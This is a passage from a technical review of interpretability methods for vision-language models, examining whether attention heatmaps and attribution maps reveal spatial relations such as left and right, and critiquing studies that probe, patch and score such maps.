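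Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches lay outside the patches that caused the activation. These non-local features were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, near the end of the encoder, where they made up about 14% of the sample. With only 100 features, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, and Han and colleagues note that their judgements were subjective. The non-local features tended to be abstract or to combine several things, such as "three" or "knight in armour". A spatial relation is that sort of concept, so non-local features may be more common among relation features than the overall rate suggests.

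### Spatial order in the background

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* directly tests where VLMs store the order of objects. The researchers made images with three items in a row or column, such as coloured squares, and asked five VLMs which item was on a given side of the middle one. They trained a linear probe on the squares' tokens, taken just after the projector, to distinguish the three positions, and it was nearly perfect on new images. They then applied the probe to the background, where its predictions formed strips. For example, it labelled the empty patches above and below the left square "left".

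Each patch's position in the grid explains part of this pattern. In Gemma-3-4B, the strips were present before the encoder's first attention layer, so at that stage they can only reflect position. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they formed over the first five to ten layers. To separate order from position, the researchers shifted the row of squares so that the same spot held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in another. A probe trained on both layouts could tell the two cases apart, while one trained on a single layout failed on the other. The squares' tokens therefore contain both their order and their absolute position.

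Next, the researchers patched in tokens from a second image in which squares of the same colours had swapped sides, so only the spatial information changed. Patching the tokens of the squares alone did not reliably change the answer, but patching them together with the squares' background strips made Qwen2-VL-7B switch to the square on the opposite side. This worked at the encoder's output and at every layer of the language model up to about layer 24. A heatmap that highlighted the two squares would therefore mark tokens that could not settle the answer by themselves. However, patching the squares alone leaves the old spatial information in the background, so the result shows which source has more influence on the answer when the two conflict. It doesn't show that any particular head reads the background.

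The researchers also removed the encoder's information about order by replacing each item's tokens with tokens from an image where that item stood alone in the centre, and taking the background from an empty image. The table gives accuracy before and after this replacement for the four models they report. Chance is 0.33.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Household objects and the like |
|---|---|---|---|
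| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.42 |

The encoder is evidently the main source of spatial information in the Qwen and Gemma models. Most scores stayed above chance because the language model can partly reconstruct the order in its middle layers and stores the result on the objects' own tokens. Once the encoder's information was gone, patching those tokens alone changed the answer. Pixtral is an exception because its language model seems to work out the order with little information from the encoder.

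The finding extends to ordinary photographs, though the highest correction rates overstate the effect. When a model had answered a left/right or above/below question wrongly, the researchers added the probe's directions to all image tokens. Using the best strength for each question, chosen afterwards, this corrected 40% of the errors in Gemma-3-4B and 54% in Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. With one strength for all questions, the rates were 27% and 43%, compared with 8% and 13%. When the researchers chose the strength on some errors and tested it on others, they corrected 22% to 38%, compared with 0% to 19% for random directions, in groups of only 21 to 41 errors.

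LLaVA-MORE was not among the five models. Its CLIP encoder adds a learned position code to each patch at the input, as Gemma's encoder does, so similar strips are likely. The vertical case may differ, because patching the encoder's output in Gemma did not change answers about squares in a column. For "above", the objects' own tokens in the language model may matter more.

Heatmaps can make background information easy to miss because many dark patches can together receive a lot of attention. Suppose a head gives each of 20 object patches a weight of 0.015 and each of the other 556 patches a weight of 0.0005. The objects get 0.30 in total and the background gets 0.28, but the background looks black because each of its patches has only a thirtieth of an object patch's weight. An author could print the two totals beside the map or, better, each region's total contribution along the feature's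 direction.

### Causal tokens outside the object

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, looked for a general relation between a token's effect and its place in the image. They gave CLIP an image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and recorded CLIP's score for how well the two matched. They then added noise to the image and restored one token at one layer to its clean value. They measured the token's effect as the share of the lost score that this recovered. They compared the effect with the overlap between the token's patch and a box around the object, calculated as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

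Across 100 samples, the correlation between effect and overlap with the object was close to zero (0.062). In five larger VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and the kind of corruption. Some tokens had large effects but no overlap with the object.

But their overlap measure exaggerates the mismatch. A single patch is much smaller than most objects, so even a patch entirely inside the box gets a low score. Kumar S and colleagues give the example of a token with an effect of 0.718 and an overlap of only 0.049. If the box has the area of about 20 patches, a patch inside it scores 1/20, or 0.05, so this token may well be on the lady. The measure also gives lower scores to patches on large objects than to patches on small ones, which can weaken a correlation across images. A comparison of the effects of tokens inside and outside the box would be easier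 to interpret. Kumar S and colleagues call their evidence from the larger models preliminary.

The tokens with no overlap are better evidence, and they are consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that some background patches contribute. But Kim and colleagues also found that most of the important tokens lay on the main object, so premise 4 seems roughly right for naming objects, with exceptions. The patching results give more reason to doubt it for spatial order.

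### Three kinds of map

Firing maps, attention heatmaps and attribution maps all put colour on the same grid of patches, but they answer different questions.

| Map | What the colour of a patch measures | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing map | The feature's activation at that patch's token | Where is the feature active? | What in the image made it active |
| Attention heatmap | The weight that one head gives the token from one reading position | Where does the head read? | How much the head copies, and what the token contains |
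| Attribution map | The estimated contribution of that part of the input image to the feature's activation | What in the image made the feature active? | Which heads carried the information, and how good the estimate is |

In the "despair" example, the firing map marks the floor and the attribution map marks the pills, and both are correct. For a relation feature that is active only on text tokens, an attribution map would trace the feature's activation at a word in the question back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the input patches. Many readers assume that an attention heatmap is this kind of map.

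An attribution map can also be wrong. One way to make the map is to cover each patch in turn and measure the feature, but this takes 576 runs per image and misses information that several patches share. Faster methods use gradients or rules for tracing contributions, and their quality varies with the setting. AttnLRP was the best of the four methods that Han and colleagues compared on CLIP features, but it had the lowest insertion score in Ayyar and colleagues' test on buildings.

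An insertion test could compare all these maps by their effect on the feature's activation. For feature 10748, the test would start from a blank image and add patches in order of L13H1's attention, recording the activation at a fixed word of the question. Further runs would add the patches by weight times value, by attribution, and at random. If the activation returned as soon as the two objects were in place, the bright patches would be enough to produce it on that image. If it returned only once the surrounding background was added, the heatmap would have left out part of what the feature depends on.

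## Whether the map shows a relation or only two objects

Premise 5 could be false even if L13H1 passes every test so far, which would show that it drives its feature, that it takes information from the bright patches, and that the tokens there contain what the photograph shows. Suppose a photograph has a cup on the left and a bottle on the right, and a head places 0.30 of its weight on each. Its heatmap fits "the cup is left of the bottle", "the bottle is right of the cup" and "the cup is next to the bottle" equally well.

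### What equal weights do to order

Equal weights can also remove the order from the head's own output. Suppose each value vector is the sum of a part for the object (c for the cup, b for the bottle) and a part for the place (l for left, r for right). With a weight of 0.5 on each object, the head's weighted sums before and after the two objects change places are

0.5(c + l) + 0.5(b + r) and 0.5(b + l) + 0.5(c + r).

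These are the same vector, so later layers can't recover the order from this head. Now suppose the head places 0.3 on whatever is on the left and 0.7 on whatever is on the right. The outputs become

0.3c + 0.7b + (0.3l + 0.7r) and 0.7c + 0.3b + (0.3l + 0.7r),

which differ by 0.4(b − c). The uneven weights have preserved the order.

*Readout Blindness* (2026) describes a related failure in the scores that VLMs use to match images with captions. Some scoring rules can't distinguish direction, although the frozen encoder's features retain it and a different rule can recover it.

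The cancellation happens only if the model represents an object in a place as the sum of an object vector and a place vector. A network with several layers can instead form a vector specific to "cup on the left", and equal attention weights would then preserve the order. Image encoders do store spatial order in the tokens of objects and their background, so a head with a perfectly balanced map may still pass the relation on, but the map can't show whether it does.

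### Lopsided maps and the swaps that explain them

An uneven map is more promising, but several rules can produce the same one. Suppose the cup is on the left, the bottle is on the right, the question is "Is the bottle right of the cup?", and the bottle is brighter on the map. The head may attend more to the right-hand object, the target, the object on the side named in the question, or bottles in general. Three swaps distinguish these rules, and the table gives the brighter object in each case.

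| What the head favours | Original | Objects exchanged in the image | Names exchanged in the question | "right" changed to "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right-hand object | bottle | cup | bottle | bottle |
| The target | bottle | bottle | cup | bottle |
| The object on the named side | bottle | cup | bottle | cup |
| Bottles | bottle | bottle | bottle | bottle |

The reading position should be the final question mark, which is the same in all four versions and comes after every word that changes. A head may attend more to an object because of its size or colour, so the experimenter needs to make the four maps for many pairs of objects and count how often the brighter object on the map changes.

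The rules differ in what they could contribute to an answer. A head that favours the right-hand object identifies which object is on the right. If a head favours the object on the named side, the model only has to check whether that object is the target to answer this question. A head that favours the target provides information about where the target is, but not about the reference object.

A model can often answer correctly from the target's position alone. If the bottle is in the right half of the picture, "right" is usually the correct answer. Cui and colleagues swapped the two object names in questions that their models had got wrong, and the models gave the same relation again in 64% to 93% of cases. They point out that a model would do this if it ignored the reference object, failed to locate the objects, or mixed up their roles. A map that is bright on both objects doesn't rule out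 that the model mixed up their roles.

Some of the information about the two objects' roles in the comparison is in the question rather than the image. Besides directions for the objects' locations, Song and colleagues found a stable direction on the question side that is associated with these roles. A heatmap covers only image tokens, so it can't show this direction.

### A head that favours the right-hand object

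The best evidence that attention weights can encode left-right order comes from a very small model in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, as CLIP does, so that each image's vector would resemble its caption's vector. Each image is a row of ten pixels. One or two of them contain an object, which is a number from 1 to 20, and the rest are empty. A typical caption is "17 is on the left of 19".

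During training, the model saw objects 1 to 15 in pairs and objects 16 to 20 only one at a time. To test whether it had learned the relation and not just a list of pairs, Yamamoto and colleagues showed it pairs made from the last five objects. Accuracy on these pairs was high when training had included enough different objects. Adding more arrangements of the same objects made little difference.

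They then removed as much of the network as they could, leaving an image encoder with one layer of four attention heads and no feed-forward network. A class token (an extra token at the start of the row) collects information from the pixels, and its vector represents the whole image. All four heads attend from the class token to the objects, so a heatmap of any of them would have two bright pixels. But head 2 usually gives more weight to the object on the right, while the other three tend to give more to the one on the left. Head 2 favors the right-hand object for 17 and 19 in either order, although that pair was not in the training data.

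To explain the preference, Yamamoto and colleagues took the attention scores apart. The input vector of each token is a token part E, which depends on the object, plus a position part P, which depends on the place in the row. If W is the product of the head's query and key matrices, the main part of the score table is

(E + P)W(E + P)ᵀ = EWEᵀ + EWPᵀ + PWEᵀ + PWPᵀ.

In the class token's row, the first term depends on which object a pixel contains, and the second depends on the pixel's position. In head 2, the second term rises steadily from left to right, which Yamamoto and colleagues call a horizontal attention gradient. Models that failed on new pairs did not have this gradient.

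In an invented example of how the two terms compete, the first adds 1.0 for object 19 and 0.4 for object 17, and the second adds 0.3 per pixel from the left.

| Image | Score of left object | Score of right object | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 at pixel 3, 19 at pixel 7 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 1.0 + 2.1 = 3.1 | right |
| 19 at pixel 3, 17 at pixel 7 | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0.4 + 2.1 = 2.5 | right |
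| 19 at pixel 3, 17 at pixel 4 | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 | left |

In the last row, the objects are so close together that the head's preference for 19 outweighs the gradient. Yamamoto and colleagues call a head's response to an image relational if the difference due to position is larger than the difference due to the objects. The share of relational responses roughly matched each head's overall lean to one side, so the gradient accounts for most of the lean.

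They also tested whether the model needs the gradient by setting the second term to zero in all four heads. Accuracy on new pairs fell to nearly 0.5, far above what the model would get by guessing among all 250 captions, which include those for single objects. The model still found the two captions with the right objects but could no longer tell which order was correct, which is the effect that ablating a relation mechanism should have.

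Even here, the attention weights are only part of the mechanism. Accuracy also fell to 0.5 when Yamamoto and colleagues removed the position part from the value vectors and left the weights alone. They conclude that weights and values probably work together. A heatmap shows only the weights, so it would look the same before and after the removal.

The result holds in some larger settings. On 4-by-4-pixel images, which the encoder reads as 16 tokens, the model reached 98% on new pairs and had the same gradient. Yamamoto and colleagues also found the result with three objects, with captions that use both "left" and "right", and in a small model that generates text.

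The model Yamamoto and colleagues studied is much simpler than LLaVA-MORE. Each object fills one pixel and always looks the same, and because the encoder has only one layer, no other pixel's content has mixed with it. The split into E and P is exact only because the input is a plain sum. Llama 3.1 rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position instead of adding position vectors to its tokens, and Yamamoto and colleagues show only in theory how this could produce a left-right bias. They leave open whether large models trained on photographs have such gradients. A heatmap can reflect a relation, as it does for their attention head, but establishing this took swapped pairs, a breakdown of the scores and an ablation.

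### Position codes in larger models

In larger models, mirroring the encoder's position codes usually produced the answer for a flipped photograph. In a grid with W columns, the edit by Cui and colleagues gives a patch in column w the code of column W − 1 − w. Without this edit, the three VLMs gave the same answer to a photograph and its flipped version on only 6% to 20% of left-right questions.

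Some of these changes come from confusing the model, since only two answers are possible, but two further results suggest that order matters as well. On What'sUp, which offers four answers, mirroring the codes turned 72% to 95% of the left-right answers into the opposite relation. Cui and colleagues also shuffled the columns at random. Shuffles that kept the order of the two objects changed 17% to 44% of answers, and shuffles that reversed it changed 19 to 31 percentage points more. But an object that changes sides also moves to the other half of the image, so the codes may affect answers through absolute position rather than order.

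Removing the horizontal code had much the same effect as the ablation in the ten-pixel model. Left-right accuracy fell to between 48% and 50% in the three models tested, while accuracy on "above" and "below" changed by at most 5.6 points. One of the three, however, answered "left" almost every time.

The left-right order of the objects seems to enter through the vision encoder. When Cui and colleagues mirrored the positions that the language model assigns to the image tokens, at most 2.8% of left-right answers changed. This is a weak test in Qwen2.5-VL because those positions barely affect its attention scores, but changing the order of the tokens also had little effect. A language-model head in these VLMs that favours the right-hand object would therefore have to select it mostly by the content of the tokens.

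In Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder, 28 of the 32 layers restrict attention to small windows, and the other four let every patch attend to every other. Mirroring the codes in only those four layers changed 95.4% of the left-right answers that depended on the image, as many as mirroring them in all 32. Mirroring them in the other 28 changed 6.7%. This is consistent with the encoder comparing distant patches, though it doesn't show where the encoder first represents the relation.

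Cui and colleagues measured answers and drew no heatmaps, but their edit would be a good way to test one. It leaves the pixels and grid squares of the cup and the bottle unchanged. A head that finds objects by name should still attend to both, even if the answer reverses. A head that attends more to the right-hand object should shift its weight to the other one. The same edit is possible in LLaVA-MORE because its CLIP encoder has a learned code for each patch, like the encoder of InternVL3, one of the models in the study.

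Such a test would have to allow for the edit's side effects. The edit lowered the accuracy of the two Qwen2.5-VL models on counting questions by 16 and 18 points and stopped Qwen2.5-VL from reading printed words correctly. A heatmap might therefore change because the model no longer recognizes the objects. Shuffles that keep the objects in order would be a suitable control.

### Attention from one object to another

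A map can also start from an object rather than a word, showing how strongly the patches of a tree attend to the patches of a truck. In *SpaRRTa*, Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of attention in two image encoders, DINOv2 and VGGT. VGGT starts from DINOv2's weights and is trained further on the 3D structure of scenes. In VGGT's later layers, an object's patches attend less to their own object and more to the other objects than they do in DINOv2.

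We would expect this redistribution if the encoder compares objects. But VGGT's advantage at representing direction is small. Kargin and colleagues trained a small classifier on the patch vectors to tell where one object lies relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, and it did at most 2.3 points better with VGGT than with DINOv2 in any of five environments. The attention result is also only a correlation, with no test of what happens if the patches can't attend to each other. And a large attention weight from tree to truck would fit any relation between the two.

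### Equal maps and different answers

If a heatmap showed how a model answers a spatial question, the map should usually change when the answer goes from right to wrong. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, found cases where it does not. They asked nine VLMs about rendered scenes of a sphere with a cube or a dog, first with two possible answers and then with a third added. One model reliably chose correctly between "left" and "right", but chose "behind" when that was added, whatever the order of the options.

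Ma and colleagues counted a scene as correct only if the model got it right under every order of the options. They searched for combinations of model, scene type and answer words in which accuracy was perfect with two options and fell by at least 80 percentage points with three. They found 55, in seven of the nine models, with an average fall of 97.8 points. They chose these extreme cases to make the cause easy to study, so the cases don't show how often models fail like this.

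Across the cases, the maps of the last token's attention to the image with two options and with three had an average correlation of 0.978. In two cases from LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 14's image attention was also measured in a region around the objects. In the first case, the region received 26% of that attention with two options and 28% with three, compared with 10% if attention were spread evenly. In the second, it received 51% and 56%, compared with 14%. By this measure, the model attended to the region around the objects at least as much when its answer was wrong as when it was right.

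The region encloses both objects, so the total inside would stay the same if weight moved from the sphere to the cube. These percentages therefore can't show which object received more attention. The correlation is better, but it can miss such a shift too. Suppose a map of 576 patches has an attention sink with a weight of 0.30, a sphere with 0.04, a cube with 0.02 and 0.0005 everywhere else. If the sphere and the cube exchange weights, the two maps still have a correlation of about 0.996, because the sink dominates both. Ma and colleagues reduced this problem in their pictures by subtracting the pattern common to the maps. But they report maps by layer, where a change in one or two heads might not be visible.

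The relation was still present inside the model. Ma and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token's vectors from cases the model answered correctly, then tested it on cases about other scenes that the model answered wrongly. The probe identified the true relation 99.8% of the time, compared with 13.7% when they replaced the image with a blank one. Chance was 25%. This result shows that the information was available, but not that the model used it.

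The answer words caused the error. When the third option was an irrelevant word such as "violin", accuracy fell by only 16.7 points. Copying the last token's vector from the two-option run into the three-option run restored the correct answer at layers from about 60% of the way through the network onward. Ma and colleagues also repaired most of the failures by training the language model on scenes of a single pair of objects, while leaving the encoder and projector unchanged. Accuracy with three options in the 55 cases rose from 2% to 92%.

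These results show that we cannot infer that a model will answer correctly from a heatmap that is bright on the right objects in the right proportions. They are less informative about premise 5, because the image and the true relation are the same in both runs. Even if a head tracked the relation perfectly, adding the word "behind" to the options need not change its map. A test of premise 5 would keep the options fixed, swap the objects, and check whether the map changes.

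### Attention on the objects and correct answers

Attention is also strongly linked to accuracy. Chen and colleagues used an object detector to mark the relevant objects in What'sUp photographs of a small object with a table or chair. For each question, they measured how well LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image overlapped with the marked areas. They then measured how well this overlap predicts a correct answer using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.52 in the first layer, 0.83 in layer 13 and 0.95 in layer 17.

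Some of the very high AUROC of 0.95 may be due to differences between relations. LLaVA-1.5 is better at "left" and "right" than at "on" and "under". A mug on a table overlaps with it in the image, while a mug to its left does not, and this could affect the measure whatever the model does. Calculating the AUROC separately for each relation would remove the effect of these differences. The measure also treats both objects alike, so it could be just as high for a model whose attention carried no information about the order of the objects.

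Chen and colleagues then multiplied the last token's attention scores for all image tokens by a coefficient before softmax. If two patches have scores of 2 and 1, the first normally gets 2.7 times the weight of the second. A coefficient of 2 raises this ratio to 7.4, which sharpens the map, and a coefficient of 0.5 lowers it to 1.6, which smooths it. Their best method sharpens the map when the model is confident and smooths it when it is not. It raised accuracy on these photographs from 60.3% to 84.9% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 48.2% to 98.2% in LLaVA-1.6.

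The share of photograph pairs for which LLaVA-1.6 got both arrangements right also rose, from 37.6% to 78.8%. This matters more for relations, because a model can't get both right by always giving the same answer. The 78.8% is oddly low, since a model with 98.2% of single answers correct should get at least 96% of complete pairs right. Perhaps some pairs in the test set were incomplete.

The gains were much smaller on everyday photographs. On VSR, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.0% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 58.8% to 62.7% in LLaVA-1.6. Chen and colleagues chose the coefficients using validation data, and the best values differed between datasets and prompts.

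So where attention goes affects spatial answers, at least in these models. The details fit better with attention helping the model find objects than with attention reading the relation between them. Sharpening attention helped with "left" and "right", but smoothing it helped with the other relations, which Chen and colleagues explain as letting the model take in areas it had missed. A model that has overlooked one of two objects can't compare them, so better attention should improve its answers even if the comparison happens elsewhere. The intervention also changed every head in every layer, so it isn't evidence that any one head responds to the relation.

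On questions in general, VLMs often attend to the right part of the image even when they answer incorrectly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. In the deeper layers of several VLMs, the marked patches got much more attention than the other patches, whether the model answered correctly or not.

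This finding is compatible with the AUROC of 0.95 because Chen and colleagues compare correct answers with wrong ones, while Liu and colleagues compare patches within an image. Both findings would hold if, for example, the relevant patches got five times as much attention as the others in correct answers and three times as much in wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues also turned the attention of the best layers into a mask, used it to highlight parts of the image, and gave the highlighted image back to the model. Accuracy improved in all four model families they tried, so the maps do locate useful evidence. But most of these questions can be answered from one place in the image, such as a word on a label. If the question were whether a cup is to the left or right of a bottle, the mask would cover both objects and could be the same in either case.

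Another experiment from *Grounding Isn't Knowing* suggests that models can identify a relation with little information from the objects' own patches. Liu and colleagues replaced the target object's image tokens with an average token. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate at drawing a box around the target fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on spatial relations fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered relation accuracy to 95.4%. When they also replaced a border one token wide around the object, it fell to 89.7%. They replaced only one object at a time, and blocking the text's attention to the object tokens in every layer reduced performance on both tasks much more. The model therefore needs some information from the objects' region, but it can often identify the relation without the details that make a heatmap look precise.

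## Measuring the direction in a heatmap

Naghashyar and colleagues judged their heatmaps by eye, which is slow and hard to repeat across hundreds of images and heads. Most existing scores for heatmaps measure location. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compared methods using the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside a hand-drawn box around the named object, so a hit on the cup counts the same whether the cup is left or right of the bottle.

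Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object that such scores measure how well a heatmap agrees with a person's box, not how well it shows what caused the answer. A model may recognize a car partly by the road, and a map that correctly showed this would score lower. Their method, RISE, covers random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's score for the answer on the masked image.

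*CREG* (Compass Relational Evidence Graph; Tan, 2026) proposes a score for direction. The method accepts any map with one number per image token, so it scores attention maps and gradient-based maps on the same scale.

### From a map to an angle

The method needs a box around each of the two objects and has four steps:

1. Place the origin at the centre of the reference object. Each patch then has a distance ρ and an angle, where 0° is right and 90° is up.
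2. Multiply each patch's value by exp(−ρ²/2σ²), where σ is 1.2 times the distance between the objects. A patch at the origin keeps its full value, a patch as far away as the target keeps 71%, and a patch twice as far away keeps 25%.
3. Divide the circle into eight sectors of 45° and add up the weighted values in each.
4. Take the angle at the middle of the sector with the largest sum, called the peak.

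The Direction Alignment Error (DAE) is the angle between this peak and the true direction from the reference object to the target. It ranges from 0° to 180° and averages 90° for random peaks. Edge Accuracy is the share of images with a DAE of at most 45°, and random peaks would score 25%.

Suppose the reference object is a bottle, a cup is four patches to its left and one patch up, and the map has three bright spots. The true direction from the bottle to the cup is 166°.

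| Spot | Position relative to the bottle | Angle | Value on the map | Distance factor | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 4 left, 1 up | 166° | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Window | 5 right, 6 up | 50° | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Table edge | 1 right, 2 down | 297° | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

If the sectors are centred on right, upper right, up and so on, the cup's sector scores highest, and its centre is at 180°. The DAE is 180° − 166° = 14°, so the image counts as correct for Edge Accuracy. The window is the brightest spot on the map, but its sector scores lower because the window is far from the bottle.

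If the window's value were 0.55, its weighted value would be 0.16. The peak would move to 45° and the DAE would rise to 121°, even though the cup's brightness had not changed. A single attention sink could have the same effect. Tan also tried averaging the directions of all eight sectors, weighted by their sums, a method less sensitive to a single bright spot. On 200 photographs, this lowered the average error from 56.0° to 49.5°.

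The sectors introduce some error. Even when the peak is in the right sector, the true direction can be up to 22.5° from the middle of that sector. If all directions are equally common, a perfect map would have an average error of about 11°, half of that maximum.

### Scores for whole-model maps

Tan scored several kinds of map for Qwen2-VL-7B, which had to say whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. One was attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020). Rollout averages the attention heads in each layer, adds a term for what each position keeps from the previous layer, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the last position. In a six-layer text model, its rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for the last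 layer's raw attention.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) presents Transformer Attribution. This method multiplies each attention table by its gradient for a chosen answer and by a relevance score traced back from that answer. It then keeps the positive values and combines the layers as rollout does. Its map depends on the chosen answer, while rollout gives the same map for every answer. Tan used a version without the relevance score.

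Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of an image network's output by that channel's average gradient for the answer, sums the channels and keeps the positive values. Tan applied it to the last layer of the vision encoder. Tan's own method multiplies each image token's vector by the gradient of the difference between two answers' scores, and ignores the sign of the result.

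The table gives the average DAE on three sets of photographs. COCO-Pairs and VG-Spatial include boxes for the objects. VSR has none, so Tan took boxes from COCO, another dataset of the same photographs, wherever the object names matched.

| Map | VSR (240 images) | COCO-Pairs (300) | VG-Spatial (296) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform inside the target's box | 36.1° | 18.8° | 18.4° |
| Transformer Attribution, simplified | 58.4° | 47.9° | 46.6° |
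| Tan's gradient method | 64.8° | 55.5° | 53.4° |
| Attention rollout | 75.3° | 76.0° | 72.0° |
| Grad-CAM | 96.8° | 84.9° | 82.6° |
| Random | 91.8° | 91.2° | about 90° |

The first row is a positive control, which shows that CREG can detect a signal on the target when we know there is one. It scores worse than 11°, probably because large boxes extend into neighbouring sectors. This map is built from the known answer, so its score is a ceiling for the other methods.

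The gap between the box and the other maps shows only that much of those maps' weight lies away from the target. Tan takes it as a first sign that attribution follows the image's layout rather than the relation. The gap alone doesn't support this, because a map that perfectly followed the target's place in the layout would score as well as the box.

Attention rollout is the method in the table closest to an attention heatmap, and it does only a little better than chance, with an Edge Accuracy of 37% to 42%. Some of the error may come from the method itself. Abnar and Zuidema warn that under a causal mask, rollout favours earlier tokens and needs a correction. Image tokens run from top to bottom, so this bias would favour the top of the picture. Tan's description of the method includes no correction.

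Qwen2-VL-7B was also weak at the task itself, answering only 41% of the COCO-Pairs questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. For Transformer Attribution, the average DAE was 35.5° when the answer was right and 56.4° when it was wrong. The 47.9° in the table is an average over all answers, most of which were wrong.

LLaVA-1.5-7B is the tested model most like LLaVA-MORE, and the four methods' scores were closer together on it. On COCO-Pairs, they ranged from 66.7° for Grad-CAM to 72.7° for rollout. On VG-Spatial, the best score was 59.9°, from Tan's own method.

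### Direction or location

A map can point from the bottle to the cup simply because it is bright on the cup. Tan ran three diagnostics to find out how much of the score comes from location alone.

The first test changed the relation being probed. For each of 200 images, Tan kept the picture and question the same and computed the map four times, once for each possible answer. If a map followed the probed relation, its peak would point left for "left" and right for "right". The peak matched the probed relation in 24.6% of the 800 cases, and maps for opposite relations were almost identical.

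This is good evidence that the maps don't depend on the relation word. But a peak that never moves will match only one of the four words, so it scores 25% even if it always falls exactly on the target. We wouldn't necessarily want the peak to move, either. The cup's position is evidence both for "left" and against "right", so a model that compared the objects properly could rely on the same patches for both words.

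If Tan's own attribution method produced these maps, it would also hide some differences. When the model's first choice is "left" and its second is "right", probing either one uses the difference between the same two scores, with only the sign reversed. The method ignores signs, so the two maps are identical whatever the model does.

The second diagnostic moved the origin. Tan kept each map of the gradient method but measured angles from other points in the image.

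| Origin | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Reference object | 55.5° | 53.4° |
| Random points | 53.6° | 51.1° |
| Background | 48.4° | 50.3° |
| Target | 22.5° | 22.5° |

Measuring direction from the reference object has no advantage over measuring it from a random point. A bright area on the target would produce this result, since it lies in the target's direction from anywhere in the picture. With these maps, DAE therefore indirectly measures how well a map locates the target.

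The 22.5° in the last row is probably an artefact, although Tan explains it by the concentration of attribution on the target. The direction from the target to itself is undefined, and 22.5° is exactly half a sector. The same value appears in both datasets, for a second model and for synthetic images of coloured squares. The confidence intervals also imply that it hardly varies between photographs. A default value in the program would explain all of this.

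The third diagnostic tried to separate direction from location with edited photographs. In one set, only the reference object moved, so the direction changed but the target's location did not. In the other, both objects moved together, which changed the target's location and kept the direction the same. Changes in direction explained 1.3% of the total variation in the results, and changes in location explained 6.9%. Differences between photographs explained most of the rest. Within photographs that appeared in both sets, the two factors had nearly equal shares of the explained variation, 49.5% and 50.5%.

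Tan concludes that the maps contain a weak directional signal and a much stronger effect of layout. When only the reference object had moved, the peak pointed in the new direction in 39.8% of cases, which is above chance. However, if the origin moved with the reference object, as the method prescribes, the peak of a map that stayed fixed on the target would always point in the new direction, so the result could occur without any directional signal. A better test would keep the origin in one place while the reference object moves.

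Tan also cut the target out of each of 60 photographs and pasted it left of, right of, above and below the reference object. The heatmap's peak followed the target 45% of the time for Qwen2-VL-7B and 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for Phi-3.5-Vision. Qwen2-VL-7B's maps therefore track the target's location to some extent, which is necessary for a good DAE but not enough to show that the maps reflect a spatial relation.

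### Accuracy without direction

The score is somewhat related to whether the model answers correctly. With Transformer Attribution, a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower DAE than a randomly chosen wrong one 62% of the time on COCO-Pairs and 65% on VSR. Replacing the model's answer with the direction of the peak raised accuracy on COCO-Pairs from 41.3% to 55.3%, but would lower it on VSR from 55.8% to 45.8%. The practical value is limited because CREG needs the boxes of both objects, and anyone who has them can calculate the direction without the model.

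A model can also answer accurately when its maps do not show the direction. On VSR, Qwen2-VL-7B got 73.8% of the "left" questions right, its best result of the four relations, but the average DAE for these questions was 91.3°, no better than random. Better accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model's maps have become more directional.

Tan nevertheless describes a low DAE as a necessary condition for directional reasoning. That would be true only if models had to represent a relation by attending to the target. The head that favours the right-hand object in the ten-pixel model of Yamamoto and colleagues is a counterexample. Its map points straight at the target when the target is on the right, but when the target is on the left, the brightest spot is on the reference object, which is at the origin, so the spot has no direction. A head that helps a model tell left from right could therefore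 get a poor average score.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. A head that locates the target by name and gives no attention to the reference object would score close to the box. Many heads that attend equally to both objects would too, because the reference object's patches surround the origin and are spread across the eight sectors, while the target's patches fall mostly into one or two.

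### Scoring the heatmaps from LLaVA-MORE

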